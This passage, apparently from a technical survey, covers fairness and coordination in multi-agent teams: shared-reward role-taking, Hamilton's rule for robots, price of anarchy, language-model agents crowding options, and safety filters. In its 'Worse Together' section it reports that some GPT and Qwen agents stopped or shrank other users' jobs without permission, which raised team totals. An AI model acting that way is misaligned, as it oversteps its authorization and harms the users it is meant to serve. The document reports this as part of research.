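The teams with shared reward did this by dividing into roles. Two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the single-pursuer captures. The reward did not determine which pursuer that would be.

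The supporters weren't sacrificed as in the close chase, because they survived and received the same reward as the captor. The arrangement is unfair only if the capture itself has value to the one who makes it, such as a fee paid to the captor's owner. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared reward can create permanent roles, but weak evidence that it harms the members who fill them.

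Grupen and colleagues measure unfairness by how far the entropy, or unpredictability, of the captor's identity falls below its value under an even split of captures. For three pursuers, the gap is 0 if each makes a third of the captures, about 0.66 bits if one makes 80% and the others 10% each, and about 1.6 bits if one makes them all.

A team that catches nothing also gets a good fairness score, since its members fail equally. Grupen and colleagues use this to explain why even their unrestricted teams look fair at speeds below 0.9. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that these teams keep catching the evader at speeds down to 0.5.

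To fix this, they gave all three pursuers the same policy. Swapping two pursuers' positions then swaps their actions, a property called *equivariance*, and so also swaps their chances of making the capture. If the pursuers are identical and equally likely to start in any position, each must have the same chance of making the capture when averaged over all games. This is fairness in expectation, since the random starting positions determine which pursuer has the better chance in a given game.

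They also tried a softer version, in which the pursuers keep separate policies but are penalized for choosing different headings in the same situation. The table shows how slow the pursuers could be before each method began to fail.

| Training | Lowest pursuer speed at which captures held up |
|---|---|
| Individual reward | Above 1.0 |
| Shared reward, identical policies | 0.9 |
| Shared reward, penalty weight of 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.7 |
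| Shared reward, no fairness rule | 0.5 |

With the penalty, fairness reduced the team's captures little or not at all down to a pursuer speed of 0.8. Below that speed, captures fell quickly when the penalty was large, and teams trained with a penalty weight of 1 did even worse than teams with identical policies. Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces performance only a little for skilled teams but a lot for unskilled ones, because slow pursuers can succeed only by taking different roles.

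These results may overstate how much the team loses by protecting its members. Equivariance rules out roles based on identity but still allows roles based on position, so a team in which the nearest pursuer waits while the other two herd the evader would pass the swap test. The penalty, however, discourages any difference in heading, including a useful one. The experiment tested only these two remedies, and a better one might reduce the loss.

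Going back to individual reward doesn't reliably prevent unfairness either. Teams with individual reward also became less fair at speeds between 0.9 and 0.6. One pursuer kept making captures, while the others received no reward and gradually lost the ability to chase.

### Who cleans the river

Later work found clearer cases of members who get nothing. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained four agents on a version of Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. They compared their method, LASE, in which each agent gives part of its reward to teammates whose actions help it, with a baseline that trained every agent on the group's total reward. The baseline team earned more in total than the LASE team, but two of the baseline's four agents received nothing.

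Kong and colleagues summarise the difference with an equality score:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is agent *i*'s reward and *N* is the number of agents. The score is 1 if all rewards are equal. The group-reward team scored about 0.50, the same as if two agents split the reward equally and two got nothing. LASE scored about 0.80.

That comparison makes LASE look better than it is. One of its agents did all the cleaning and collected no apples. Even if the other three had collected equal numbers, the score without gifts would have been at most 0.75, so the 0.80 must include gifts. Whether gifts should count depends on what they are worth to the member. A gift compensates the member if it is paid to the agent's owner, but not if it is only a number used to train the agent.

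The results for individual agents come from a single training run, because a different agent may end up cleaning in each run. If a designer averages logs over many runs, every agent might appear to clean equally often, even though each trained team has one agent that does nothing else. The designer should therefore compare members within each team before averaging across runs.

What the members would get without the team also matters. Agents that Kong and colleagues trained only on their own rewards hardly cleaned and earned almost nothing. The two unrewarded agents in the group-reward team were therefore little worse off than they would have been among selfish agents, but they got no share of the gains from cooperation. A floor at the disagreement point wouldn't help them, because it would be close to zero. Maximizing the Nash product would help, because the product is zero whenever a member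 gains nothing.

An altruistic agent does worst among selfish ones. When Kong and colleagues put one group-reward agent in a team with three selfish learners, it did all the cleaning and earned nothing. A LASE agent in the same position used gifts to get one of the others to clean, and the group earned about as much as it had with the group-reward agent.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, found the same pattern without counting gifts. In their version of Cleanup, two of the four agents start near the waste and two near the apples. When trained on the group's average reward, one agent took most of the apples and another mainly cleaned. The Gini coefficient, which is 1 minus the equality score, was 0.558. Their own method gave a coefficient of 0.223 with a similar average reward.

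Kim and Sycara's method gives each agent two learning signals, one for its own reward and one for the team's average. When the signals conflict, the agent follows the one whose reward is currently lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. An agent below the average therefore improves its own reward without lowering the team's. Kim and Sycara prove that everyone's rewards converge under this rule if such conflicts keep occurring, though they note that the conflicts may not continue in practice.

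They also report the mean, the geometric mean and the lowest reward side by side, which makes a neglected member easy to spot. If pursuer A always leads the close chase, the mean is 6.67 and the other two are 0.

Unequal rewards don't always mean that the team has sacrificed someone. In another of Kim and Sycara's games, a green and a red agent each earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Fifteen of every sixteen coins are green. The team earns the most when each collects only its own colour, and green then earns 15 times as much as red. Red earns less because there are fewer red coins, not because it gives anything up for green.

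Here green would have to sacrifice reward for the two to be equal. If red took every red coin and about 23% of the green ones, both would earn about 0.28 points per coin, and the total would fall from 1 to about 0.56. A designer who takes the log as proof of exploitation could give up 44% of the team's reward to correct it.

Logs also don't show who depends on whom. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained agents to base their decisions on readable estimates, such as where a teammate is and which way it faces. The effect of overwriting an estimate shows how much the agent relies on it. In a cooking game, overwriting an idle agent's estimates about itself left the team's reward unchanged, so it wasn't contributing.

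In a version of Cleanup, the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 fell together under such tests, which suggested that the two were cooperating. Closer analysis showed that Agent 1 was relying on Agent 4. It watched where Agent 4 was facing and where the nearest pollution was, then ran to the apples that grew after Agent 4 cleaned. When the test disrupted this routine, Agent 1 got in Agent 2's way.

### Hamilton's rule for robots

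These tests show what a member loses and how often, but not whether the team should accept the loss. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt a rule from biology to that question. Hamilton's rule explains when evolution favours an act that costs one animal and helps another:

r × B ≥ C

*B* is the benefit to the recipient, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely the helper and recipient are related. In Butler and Egerstedt's example, a lioness feeds her sister's cub, which would otherwise starve. *B* is one cub and *C* is the equivalent of a quarter of a cub. With *r* = 0.5, the benefit counts as half a cub, which is more than the cost, so the rule favours feeding the cub.

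For robots, Butler and Egerstedt replace offspring with progress towards a goal and relatedness with relative importance. If robot *i*'s task has importance wᵢ and robot *j*'s has importance wⱼ, then r = wⱼ/wᵢ. Multiplying both sides of the rule by wᵢ gives

wⱼ × Bⱼ ≥ wᵢ × Cᵢ.

A robot should therefore accept a loss when the importance-weighted benefit to others is at least as large. A linear pool makes the same comparison, so the rule gives a member no extra protection. With equal importance, A should give up the detour and lead a close chase, because its teammates' gain of 8 points exceeds its own loss of 6. As before, a charge of more than 2 for replacing A changes the answer.

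The rule also doesn't settle who should make the sacrifice, so someone still has to choose one of the three. B and C would reach the same conclusion as A, and if all three acted on it, they would all drive into the gap in front.

Butler and Egerstedt illustrate the rule with two robots that want to swap places. Each measures its productivity by how directly and quickly it moves towards its target. When the robots come close, a built-in repulsion pushes them apart. If they meet head-on, each robot's drive towards its target exactly cancels the repulsion, and both stop.

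The altruism rule breaks this deadlock by allowing a robot only movements that help the other at least as much as they hurt itself. When the robots are equally important, both move around each other. When the blue robot is less important, it backs away from its target until there is room to pass and then takes the longer way round.

Butler and Egerstedt point out that the cost and benefit in the example have different units. A robot's movement immediately changes its own distance to the target, but it affects the other robot only by changing the gap between them, which then changes the strength of the repulsion. The cost is therefore a rate of progress and the benefit is a change in such a rate, so comparing them is like comparing a speed with an acceleration.

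They solve this by calculating both as changes in the rate of progress. Each robot must then also know the positions of its neighbours' neighbours and estimate how its own control signal is about to change. The repulsion must also vary smoothly with position. The correction only makes the physical units match, so the designer still has to decide how much one robot's progress is worth compared with another's.

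Butler and Egerstedt prove that if every robot follows the corrected rule and any two neighbours affect each other, the importance-weighted total moves towards the goals, although individual robots may still move away from theirs. In a simulation with eight robots, one had an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000 and the rest 1. The others got out of the first robot's way, which took some of them further from their own goals. *r*, which can't exceed 1 in biology, can be a million here, so a robot may have to accept a loss a million times larger than the other robot's gain.

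Their paper opens with the question of whether robots should sacrifice themselves for the team, but the simulations involve only detours. The rule measures progress at each instant, and a robot can make excellent progress until something destroys it. A designer who wants to use the rule for dangerous tasks must add the risk of destruction to the cost. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) moves toward this by applying a similar rule to robots that explore risky areas. A robot may leave its own best path to reduce others' risk or avoid duplicating their work, if the collective benefit exceeds its own loss.

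Karam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems*, apply the rule to whole teams that lend each other robots. A transfer is allowed only if the receiving team's weighted gain exceeds the giving team's weighted loss. If all robots are identical and each extra robot adds no more than the one before, a series of such transfers leads to the best overall allocation. This result isn't guaranteed when robots have different abilities, so Karam and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the transfers.

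In five physical trials of a firefighting task with 15 robots, the teams that exchanged robots reached the modelled threshold for stopping the fire every time, while fixed teams reached it in two out of five. The trials show that moving robots to where they are needed is valuable, but not that Hamilton's rule is the best way to choose the moves, because the fixed teams couldn't exchange robots at all.

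Karam and colleagues also provide a useful way to set the penalty for losing a robot. They define a team's loss from giving up a robot as the value of the team's mission with the robot minus the value without it. The loss of the same robot may therefore be small for a team with three others like it and very large for a team that relies on it for its only long-range sensor.

### Expendable machines and people

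The case for sacrificing machines is strong when one owner pays for the losses and receives the gains. Butler and Egerstedt note that a team can continue after losing a robot, while a lone robot can't, which is one reason to send teams into dangerous places. An owner who refuses to risk any robot gives up part of that advantage. If the charge for losing a robot covers its replacement and lost future work, and the sacrifice still comes out ahead, there is little reason to forbid it. Which robot is sacrificed matters only if differences in wear or a rare ability make some robots more expensive to lose than others.

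Adding up gains and losses is less convincing when members stand for people. Aloor and colleagues warn that an efficient transport system may give some vehicles or users much worse results than others. Suppose a routing system delays one driver by 10 minutes so that 11 others each save one minute. With equal weights, the delay satisfies Hamilton's rule because the total saving is greater than the loss. The driver might agree to such a system if everyone were equally likely to be delayed. But if the same driver loses 10 minutes every morning because they live beside the diversion, the others' savings don't make up for it.

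Importance weights are also harder to defend when they rank people rather than tasks. Most people would accept giving an ambulance priority over delivery vans, even when their own van has to wait. But if customers who pay more get priority, those who lose time may never have agreed to that ranking.

For such teams, the designer should compare each person's results over weeks or months with what that person would have had without the system. If the log shows that someone persistently loses, the designer should rotate the burden or compensate that person. The delayed driver could receive a credit against road tolls. But compensation works only if the person can still use it, so for serious injury or death the designer should limit each person's risk before adding up anyone's gains.

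## Measuring what purely local rules lose

A team plan can't sacrifice a member that follows only its own rule, but the team may miss results that every member would have preferred. Hager and Durrant-Whyte raised this objection to purely local control in 1986 but didn't measure the loss. To measure it, a designer has to predict what the members will do when each decides for itself, and compare that with the best they could do together.

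### Nash equilibrium and the price of anarchy

The standard prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint decision in which no member can raise its own utility by changing only its own action. Person-by-person optimality is the special case in which every member's utility is the team utility. The *price of anarchy* is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost.

Suppose ten delivery robots must cross a warehouse. The long corridor always takes 10 minutes, and the short one takes as many minutes as there are robots in it. If all ten use the short corridor, each needs 10 minutes and none would save time by switching, so this is an equilibrium. It takes 100 robot-minutes in total. Sending five robots each way takes 5 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 75 robot-minutes, the minimum, so the price of anarchy is 100/75, or about 1.33.

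In other equilibria, nine robots take the short corridor and one takes the long one, for a total of 91 minutes. No equilibrium has a lower total, so 16 of the 25 lost minutes result from the robots' objectives, which count each robot's own time and ignore the delay it causes the others. The other 9 minutes depend only on which equilibrium the robots reach. If all ten robots were taking the short corridor, one that gave any weight to the others' delays would switch to the long one, because its own trip would take no longer.

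The three pursuers' losses can be split in the same way. Suppose the detour needs all three, and a pursuer that leaves any joint plan gets 4 by hunting alone. The close chase, worth 20 in total, isn't an equilibrium, because its leader would leave. The detour, worth 18, and hunting alone, worth 12, are both equilibria. If the pursuers hunt alone, they lose 2 points because of their individual goals and 6 because they failed to coordinate. They could recover the 6 by talking, since they all prefer the detour to hunting alone, but recovering the other 2 would require one of them to lead the close chase and accept being destroyed.

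Designers should report the loss itself as well as the ratio, because the same loss can give different ratios. If every robot also spends 10 minutes loading, the loss in the warehouse is still 25 minutes, but the price of anarchy falls to 200/175, or 1.14. Xu and colleagues point out that the price of anarchy compares an equilibrium with the lowest sum of the members' own costs. If the team has goals beyond those of its members, the designer should use the team's cost in both the numerator and the denominator.

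### Two robots that share a goal

Members can lose out even when they agree completely about what they want. Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, show this with two robots that start at the same point on a line and want to be further apart. One moves to *x* and the other to *y*, and both try to minimise

cost = 0.5(x² + y²) + exp(−((x − y)/1.5)²).

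The first part penalizes moving, and the second penalizes being close together. If neither robot moves, the first part is 0 and the second is 1, so the cost is 1.0.

Suppose one robot moves a small distance *d* alone. The movement term rises by 0.5d², while the penalty falls by only about 0.44d², so the total rises. Longer moves don't help either, because the reduction in the penalty gets smaller relative to the movement term. Standing still is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

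The robots can open the same gap by each moving *d*/2 in opposite directions. Because the price depends on the square of the distance, two half-length moves cost 0.25d² in total, which is less than the saving. To find the best gap, let each robot move a distance *c* and write *s* for *c*². The cost is then

s + exp(−1.78s),

which is lowest when 1.78 × exp(−1.78s) = 1. This gives an exponential of 0.5625 and an *s* of about 0.324, for a total of 0.886. Each robot moves about 0.57. By standing still, the robots pay 13% more than they need to, although they have the same goal and both know the formula.

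The trap exists only when the penalty for moving, which is 0.5 in the formula, is between about 0.44 and 0.89. Below that range, a robot would gain by moving alone, and above it, standing still would be the best joint decision.

The trap is also easy to escape if the robots take turns. If something knocks one robot 0.1 to the right, the other's best reply is to move about 0.39 to the left. The first robot's best move is then to about 0.57, which brings the pair almost to the optimum. But if both reply at the same time, they never reach it. One moves out by 0.57 while the other returns to the start, then they swap, and the cost stays at about 1.03. A small nudge wouldn't help the two robots that both keep right in a corridor, because they can't make small moves.

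### Why a convex cost removes the trap

If a team's cost is smooth and bowl-shaped, the team can always lower it from any other point by moving straight towards the lowest point. The slope in that direction is the sum of the slopes from each member's part of the move. Since the sum is negative, at least one member's slope must be negative, so that member can lower the cost alone. A team decision that no member can improve alone is therefore the best for the team.

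The two-robot cost function isn't convex. At the starting point every slope is zero, but the function curves downwards when the robots move in opposite directions. Raising the movement penalty to 0.89 or more makes it convex everywhere, which removes the trap.

In 1962, Radner proved a more general result for teams whose members hold different information. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes it as the first result to connect decisions that no member can improve alone with decisions that are best for the whole team. It applies to *static* teams, in which no member's action changes what another member observes. The cost must be convex and differentiable in the members' actions and meet a technical condition that later work relaxed because it fails in some applications.

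*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* also weakens the convexity requirement. It requires only that the expected cost be convex given everything the members observe between them, rather than that the cost be convex in every possible state. Uncertainty that nobody can resolve may therefore remove a trap that would exist if the members knew the exact state.

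### When members have different goals

Convexity alone doesn't help if each member minimises its own cost, as the warehouse robots do. Xu and colleagues give an exact condition for the case in which each member picks one number between two limits, all the costs are smooth, the team's cost is convex, and each member's cost is convex in its own choice. It uses *marginal cost*, the rate at which a cost changes as a member raises its number slightly. Every equilibrium is best for the team if and only if each member meets one of two conditions there:

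- the team's marginal cost for that member's choice is zero, so the team has no reason to change it
- the team's and the member's marginal costs have the same sign close to that choice, so both would push the member against the same limit.

As an example, suppose two robots each send between 0 and 2 units of data over a shared link. Robot *i* sends uᵢ, the average of the two amounts is ū, and the robot's cost is

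uᵢ² + uᵢ × ū − 4uᵢ.

The three terms in each robot's cost are the energy it uses, the congestion it suffers and the benefit of the data. The team's cost is the sum of the two robots' costs. The team does best if each robot sends 1 unit, but in equilibrium each sends about 1.14 because it ignores the congestion it causes the other. At that point a robot's own marginal cost is zero while the team's is positive, so the condition fails. If the link allowed at most 0.8 units per robot, both robots would send 0.8. That equilibrium would be optimal because the team's cost would also be lowest at the limit.

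When the condition fails, Xu and colleagues limit how far any equilibrium can lie from the team's best decision, provided that the team has only one:

distance ≤ ξ / κ

Here κ is the minimum upward curvature of the team's cost in any direction, and ξ is an upper bound on the total gap between the members' marginal costs and the team's. The members' choices therefore stay close to the optimum if their marginal costs nearly match the team's or if the team's cost is strongly curved. Part of ξ comes from members who price energy or congestion differently from the team. The rest comes from the effect of each member's choice on the others, which remains even when they all use the team's prices.

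In the link example, the prices are the same, and the gap for each robot is half of what the other sends, or at most 1. The curvature κ is 2, so the limit on the distance is √(1² + 1²)/2, or about 0.71. The true distance between (1, 1) and (1.14, 1.14) is only 0.20, and the team loses 2% of its net benefit.

For quadratic costs in general, the team's cost is the sum over its *N* members of

αuᵢ² + βuᵢū + γuᵢ.

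A member's marginal cost matches the team's everywhere if the member replaces α with α − β/N and β with 2β, and keeps γ. Each robot on the link would then give congestion twice the weight and its own energy half the weight, and the equilibrium would be 1 unit each.

Xu and colleagues tested the limit on a road network with 24 junctions and 31 roads, where four vehicles divided their traffic among routes. In four cases, the true distances were 0.17, 0.24, 0.34 and 0.58, and the calculated limits were 0.93, 1.78, 1.68 and 2.42. The limits are four to seven times too large, and they put the second and third cases in the wrong order. A designer can use them to check that a loss will be small, but they aren't precise enough for choosing between similar designs. *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (2025) gives a limit for a simpler traffic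 problem that also covers teams with several equally good solutions.

### Language-model agents with conflicting goals

The losses from purely local goals are clearest in games where each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do. In one version of the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it. The contributions are doubled and split equally among all players. Each player gets 2 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes 1 point gets back only 0.5 from that contribution in a group of four, and about 0.03 in a group of 64. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, and discussion among the players doesn't change the incentives.

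Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies for this game and two other social dilemmas, some to serve the player and others to serve the group. Each game lasted 20 rounds. The researchers then simulated 512 users who played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher rewards. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total reward was low. The players were anonymous and couldn't communicate, so the simulation shows what imitation leads to without reputations or agreements.

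### Language-model agents that crowd the same option

Agents can do just as badly in games where selfishness should do no harm. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads each day. A road takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on it, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. The even split gives the lowest possible average and is the only equilibrium unless agents choose at random. The price of anarchy for such fixed choices is therefore 1, so by that measure local decisions should lose nothing.

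The result depended on a message that all the agents received every day.

| Daily message | Average travel time in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowding moved to the other road. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. This split wasn't an equilibrium, yet the crowd didn't break up in any of the ten groups over 100 rounds. The agents therefore failed to minimize their own travel times as well as the group's.

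People handled the same warning much better. Six groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with it, as did six groups that saw the travel times. Some people consistently followed the warning and others went against it, whereas the copies of the model nearly all responded alike. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If such agents worked for clients, the clients would bear most of the delay.

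The warning's effect varied by model. It added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting the original model reason cut the average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. Every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to try to outguess one another.

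Giving identical agents different inputs should help if the trouble is that they respond identically. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested this with nine agents that each had one job to finish and one round left. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. All the agents saw a record that A had just recovered from a failure. In most of the five models tested, nearly all the agents chose A, which completed six jobs and left B idle. An agent at A had a two-thirds chance of success, while a lone agent at B would have been certain to succeed.

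The researchers then showed each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. Either all nine agents saw the same number or each saw a different one.

| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The overall share of jobs sent to A was almost the same whether the numbers matched or differed, so the gain came from spreading the jobs within each group. But Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every job to A, and GPT-6 Luna hardly changed. Haiku did spread its jobs when prompted to choose B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, completing 7.46 on average.

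These results fit the earlier point that pursuers need a shared coin to decide who leads. A shared coin works for the pursuers because each knows its own place on the list, so they can respond differently to the same result. The nine agents had no such places, and a shared number made whole groups move together. Separate random numbers spread them out but still left some capacity unused, because the number of agents sent to each server varied. If nine agents choose independently with the same probabilities, they complete at most 7.40 jobs on average. To complete eight every time in a single round, they must coordinate so that six or seven go to A and the rest to B.

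### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

In most practical settings, goals and coordination are mixed. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, chosen so that the users' requests competed for something but left room for compromise:

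- 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs
- 4 programmers want their changes merged before a software release
- 17 to 52 callers contact a fully booked clinic, and the urgent ones need appointments
- 4 to 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip.

The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, with Claude Sonnet 5 in brackets. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

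| Setting | One agent for all users | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% (32%) | 30% (12%) |
| Software release | 92% (93%) | 81% (78%) |
| Clinic | 84% (74%) | 71% (65%) |

In the remaining setting, one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

Being able to send messages helped in some settings but not in others. Without messages, the teams that shared a computing budget reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus and 2% with Sonnet. In matched runs of the clinic task, however, Opus teams reached 81% without messages and 70% with them. The clinic's agents could see a shared calendar and patient notes, so they could coordinate without writing to each other. For the shared orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent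 that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only 47% to 67% of cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus runs, compared with 46% for rerunning them unchanged.

That last failure is clearly one of coordination, and the clinic's failures don't look like selfishness either. When Opus agents missed a deadline, they had often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on whatever they heard and book before ending the call raised success to 95%. The single agent reached 84%, but without those instructions.

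The computing budget results are harder to interpret. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. Jobs started automatically, so an agent that did nothing left its user's jobs to compete for the budget. The inactive agents may have been neglecting the task or waiting for others to cut back. Adding a team lead with orders to rank jobs by value raised the performance of teams of 4 and 8 above that of the single agent. But this change gave the teams both a coordinator and a common objective, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two had been missing.

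Some agents also raised the total at other users' expense. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a designer who looks only at the total would miss the problem.

A designer can separate the two kinds of loss by giving members the same information, a working communication channel and clear roles, while leaving their objectives unchanged. Any performance this recovers had been lost to poor coordination. If members understand a better plan but still refuse to do their part, the remaining loss comes from their objectives, and more communication won't recover it.

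### When local rules are good enough

These comparisons leave out some advantages of local rules, such as needing little communication, which can greatly reduce the computation required. In *Worse Together*, one pass through 74 scenarios used about 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes) when Opus teams could exchange messages.

Local rules also keep working when a central program fails. If the pursuers' executive loses its radio, a team that depends on the executive's orders has no plan, while pursuers that follow whatever they see can keep chasing. This protection is weaker when all members run the same model, because one misleading message can affect every copy in the same way.

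Response time also matters, because a robot that travels at 2 metres per second and waits half a second for instructions covers a metre before it can respond. When an obstacle appears suddenly, a mediocre decision made on the spot may be better than an excellent one that comes too late to avoid a collision.

The loss may also be too small to justify coordination. In the two-robot example, an agreement saves 0.114, so it isn't worthwhile if the overhead of messaging exceeds that. In the server experiment, spare capacity can remove the loss entirely. If only six jobs are left, or the agents have another round, everyone can choose server A and every job still gets done. Local decisions also reach the team's optimum without messages if the members' incentives meet Xu and colleagues' condition.

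A team often needs to coordinate only at certain moments. Probine and colleagues extended their example to robots that move over six steps and may waste effort by swapping places. Joint planning at steps 4 and 5 was enough to prevent this, so the robots could decide separately at the other steps. With ten steps, more things could go wrong, and the best policy mostly used joint planning from step 3 to step 8. The method assumes that the designer can list the likely outcomes in advance and that the robots are equally likely to end up in any of them. An equilibrium analysis would have missed the crowding among language-model agents, so designers working with such agents should run the actual group before deciding that local rules are good enough.

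## Letting a member depart from the team's plan

A team that follows a joint plan still needs a rule for when a member may leave it. In the mixed method of 1986, a pursuer had both the executive's incentive to chase an evader and its own incentive to avoid obstacles. Hager and Durrant-Whyte don't say how the pursuers weighed the two incentives. The simplest rule that fits their description is that a pursuer follows the stronger one.

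### The maximum of two incentives

Under that rule, a pursuer picks the heading θ with the highest value of

V(θ) = max{T(θ), w × M(θ)}.

Here T is the team's incentive, M is the member's own incentive, and *w* is the weight on M. The formula is a reconstruction and doesn't come from the 1986 paper.

Suppose the evader is straight ahead, at 0°, behind a wide obstacle. The obstacle blocks every heading up to 50°, and the best way round it is at 60°. Both incentives are bell curves with a standard deviation of 40°:

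T(θ) = exp(−½(θ/40)²) and M(θ) = exp(−½((θ − 60)/40)²).

| Heading | Team's incentive | Member's incentive | Average | Maximum, if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60° | 0.32 | 1 | 0.66 | 1 |

An equal-weight sum of the objectives peaks at 30°, which turns the pursuer away from the evader and still drives it into the obstacle. If the team utility is the maximum of the objectives instead, 30° scores lower than both 0° and 60°, so the pursuer commits to one of those two angles.

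The sum produces a compromise here only because the curves are wide. Their peaks are 1.5 standard deviations apart, which is below the threshold of 2 in the earlier test. If the standard deviation were 20°, the peaks would be 3 standard deviations apart, and the sum would stop producing a compromise too. It would instead have two peaks, one within a degree of 0° and the other within a degree of 60°. The 1986 picture, in which some pursuers swerve and others drive on, is therefore consistent with either formula.

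With equal weights, 0° and 60° tie, but 0° is acceptable only while the obstacle is far away. The designer can fix this by raising the local weight as the obstacle gets closer, for example with *w* = 10/*d*, where *d* is the distance in metres. Beyond 10 metres the pursuer chases the evader, and within 10 metres it turns to 60°. With the same weights, the sum with wide curves makes the pursuer turn gradually, to 12° at 20 metres, 30° at 10 metres and 48° at 5 metres. If the angles stay fixed, its heading doesn't clear the edge of the obstacle until 4.2 metres, which may be too late for a robot with a wide turning circle.

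The maximum, however, ignores the weaker incentive, which breaks the 1986 unanimity condition. For example, if a way round at −90° were equally safe, the pursuer might take it, even though 60° is better for the chase. The two incentives also need a common scale, because doubling the units of the member's incentive moves the swerve from 10 metres to 20.

### Switches, safety filters and refusals

A designer can avoid comparing incentives by letting fixed conditions trigger the exception. *A Model for Multi-Agent Autonomy That Uses Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes a two-hour night trial on the Charles River in Boston, in which eight robot boats ran a scenario about sampling algae blooms. Each boat's strongest opinion about what to do determined modes such as exploring, while fixed rules switched on safety modes such as returning or stopping. These rules are easy to inspect and test, but a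 boat that has stopped does nothing for the team.

A *safety filter* instead changes the team's command as little as possible. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the standard way to build one. The designer writes a function *h* that is zero or positive whenever the robot is safe. At each moment, the filter then picks the command closest to the original one that satisfies

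rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. The robot may approach danger, but ever more slowly as *h* nears zero. If noise pushes it into the unsafe region, where *h* is negative, the condition forces *h* to rise again.

Suppose *h* is the distance to a small obstacle minus a margin of 2 metres, γ is 0.5 per second, and the team orders a robot to drive straight at the obstacle at 2 metres per second. At 10 metres, *h* is 8 and the robot may approach at up to 4 metres per second, so the filter does nothing. It begins to act at 6 metres, where the limit falls to 2 metres per second. A robot with brakes must slow to 1 metre per second by the time it is 4 metres away. The 1986 pursuers can't brake, so they would have to steer away from the direct line to the obstacle, by 41° at 5 metres and by 60° at 4 metres. Because the filter stays close to the team's command, it would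 choose a route at 60° over one at −90°.

How much the filter reduces the team's performance depends partly on how often it intervenes. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026), simulated teams of 40 to 100 robots had no collisions, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of their commands. In *SAGE* (2026), which studies robots that work alongside people, a filter cut the number of steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand but lowered task success from 67.3% to 59.3%. A better training method raised success to 71.0% with the filter still in place.

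Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) explain in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that a filter corrects a robot's unsafe actions during training before they do damage, so the robot never experiences the consequences and rates those actions too highly.

A filter also doesn't protect a member whose loss isn't a physical danger, such as the agent that cleans the river while its teammates collect apples. That member needs a *right to refuse* any plan that would leave it below its disagreement point. With this right, pursuer A can turn down the lead in the close chase and still join the detour.

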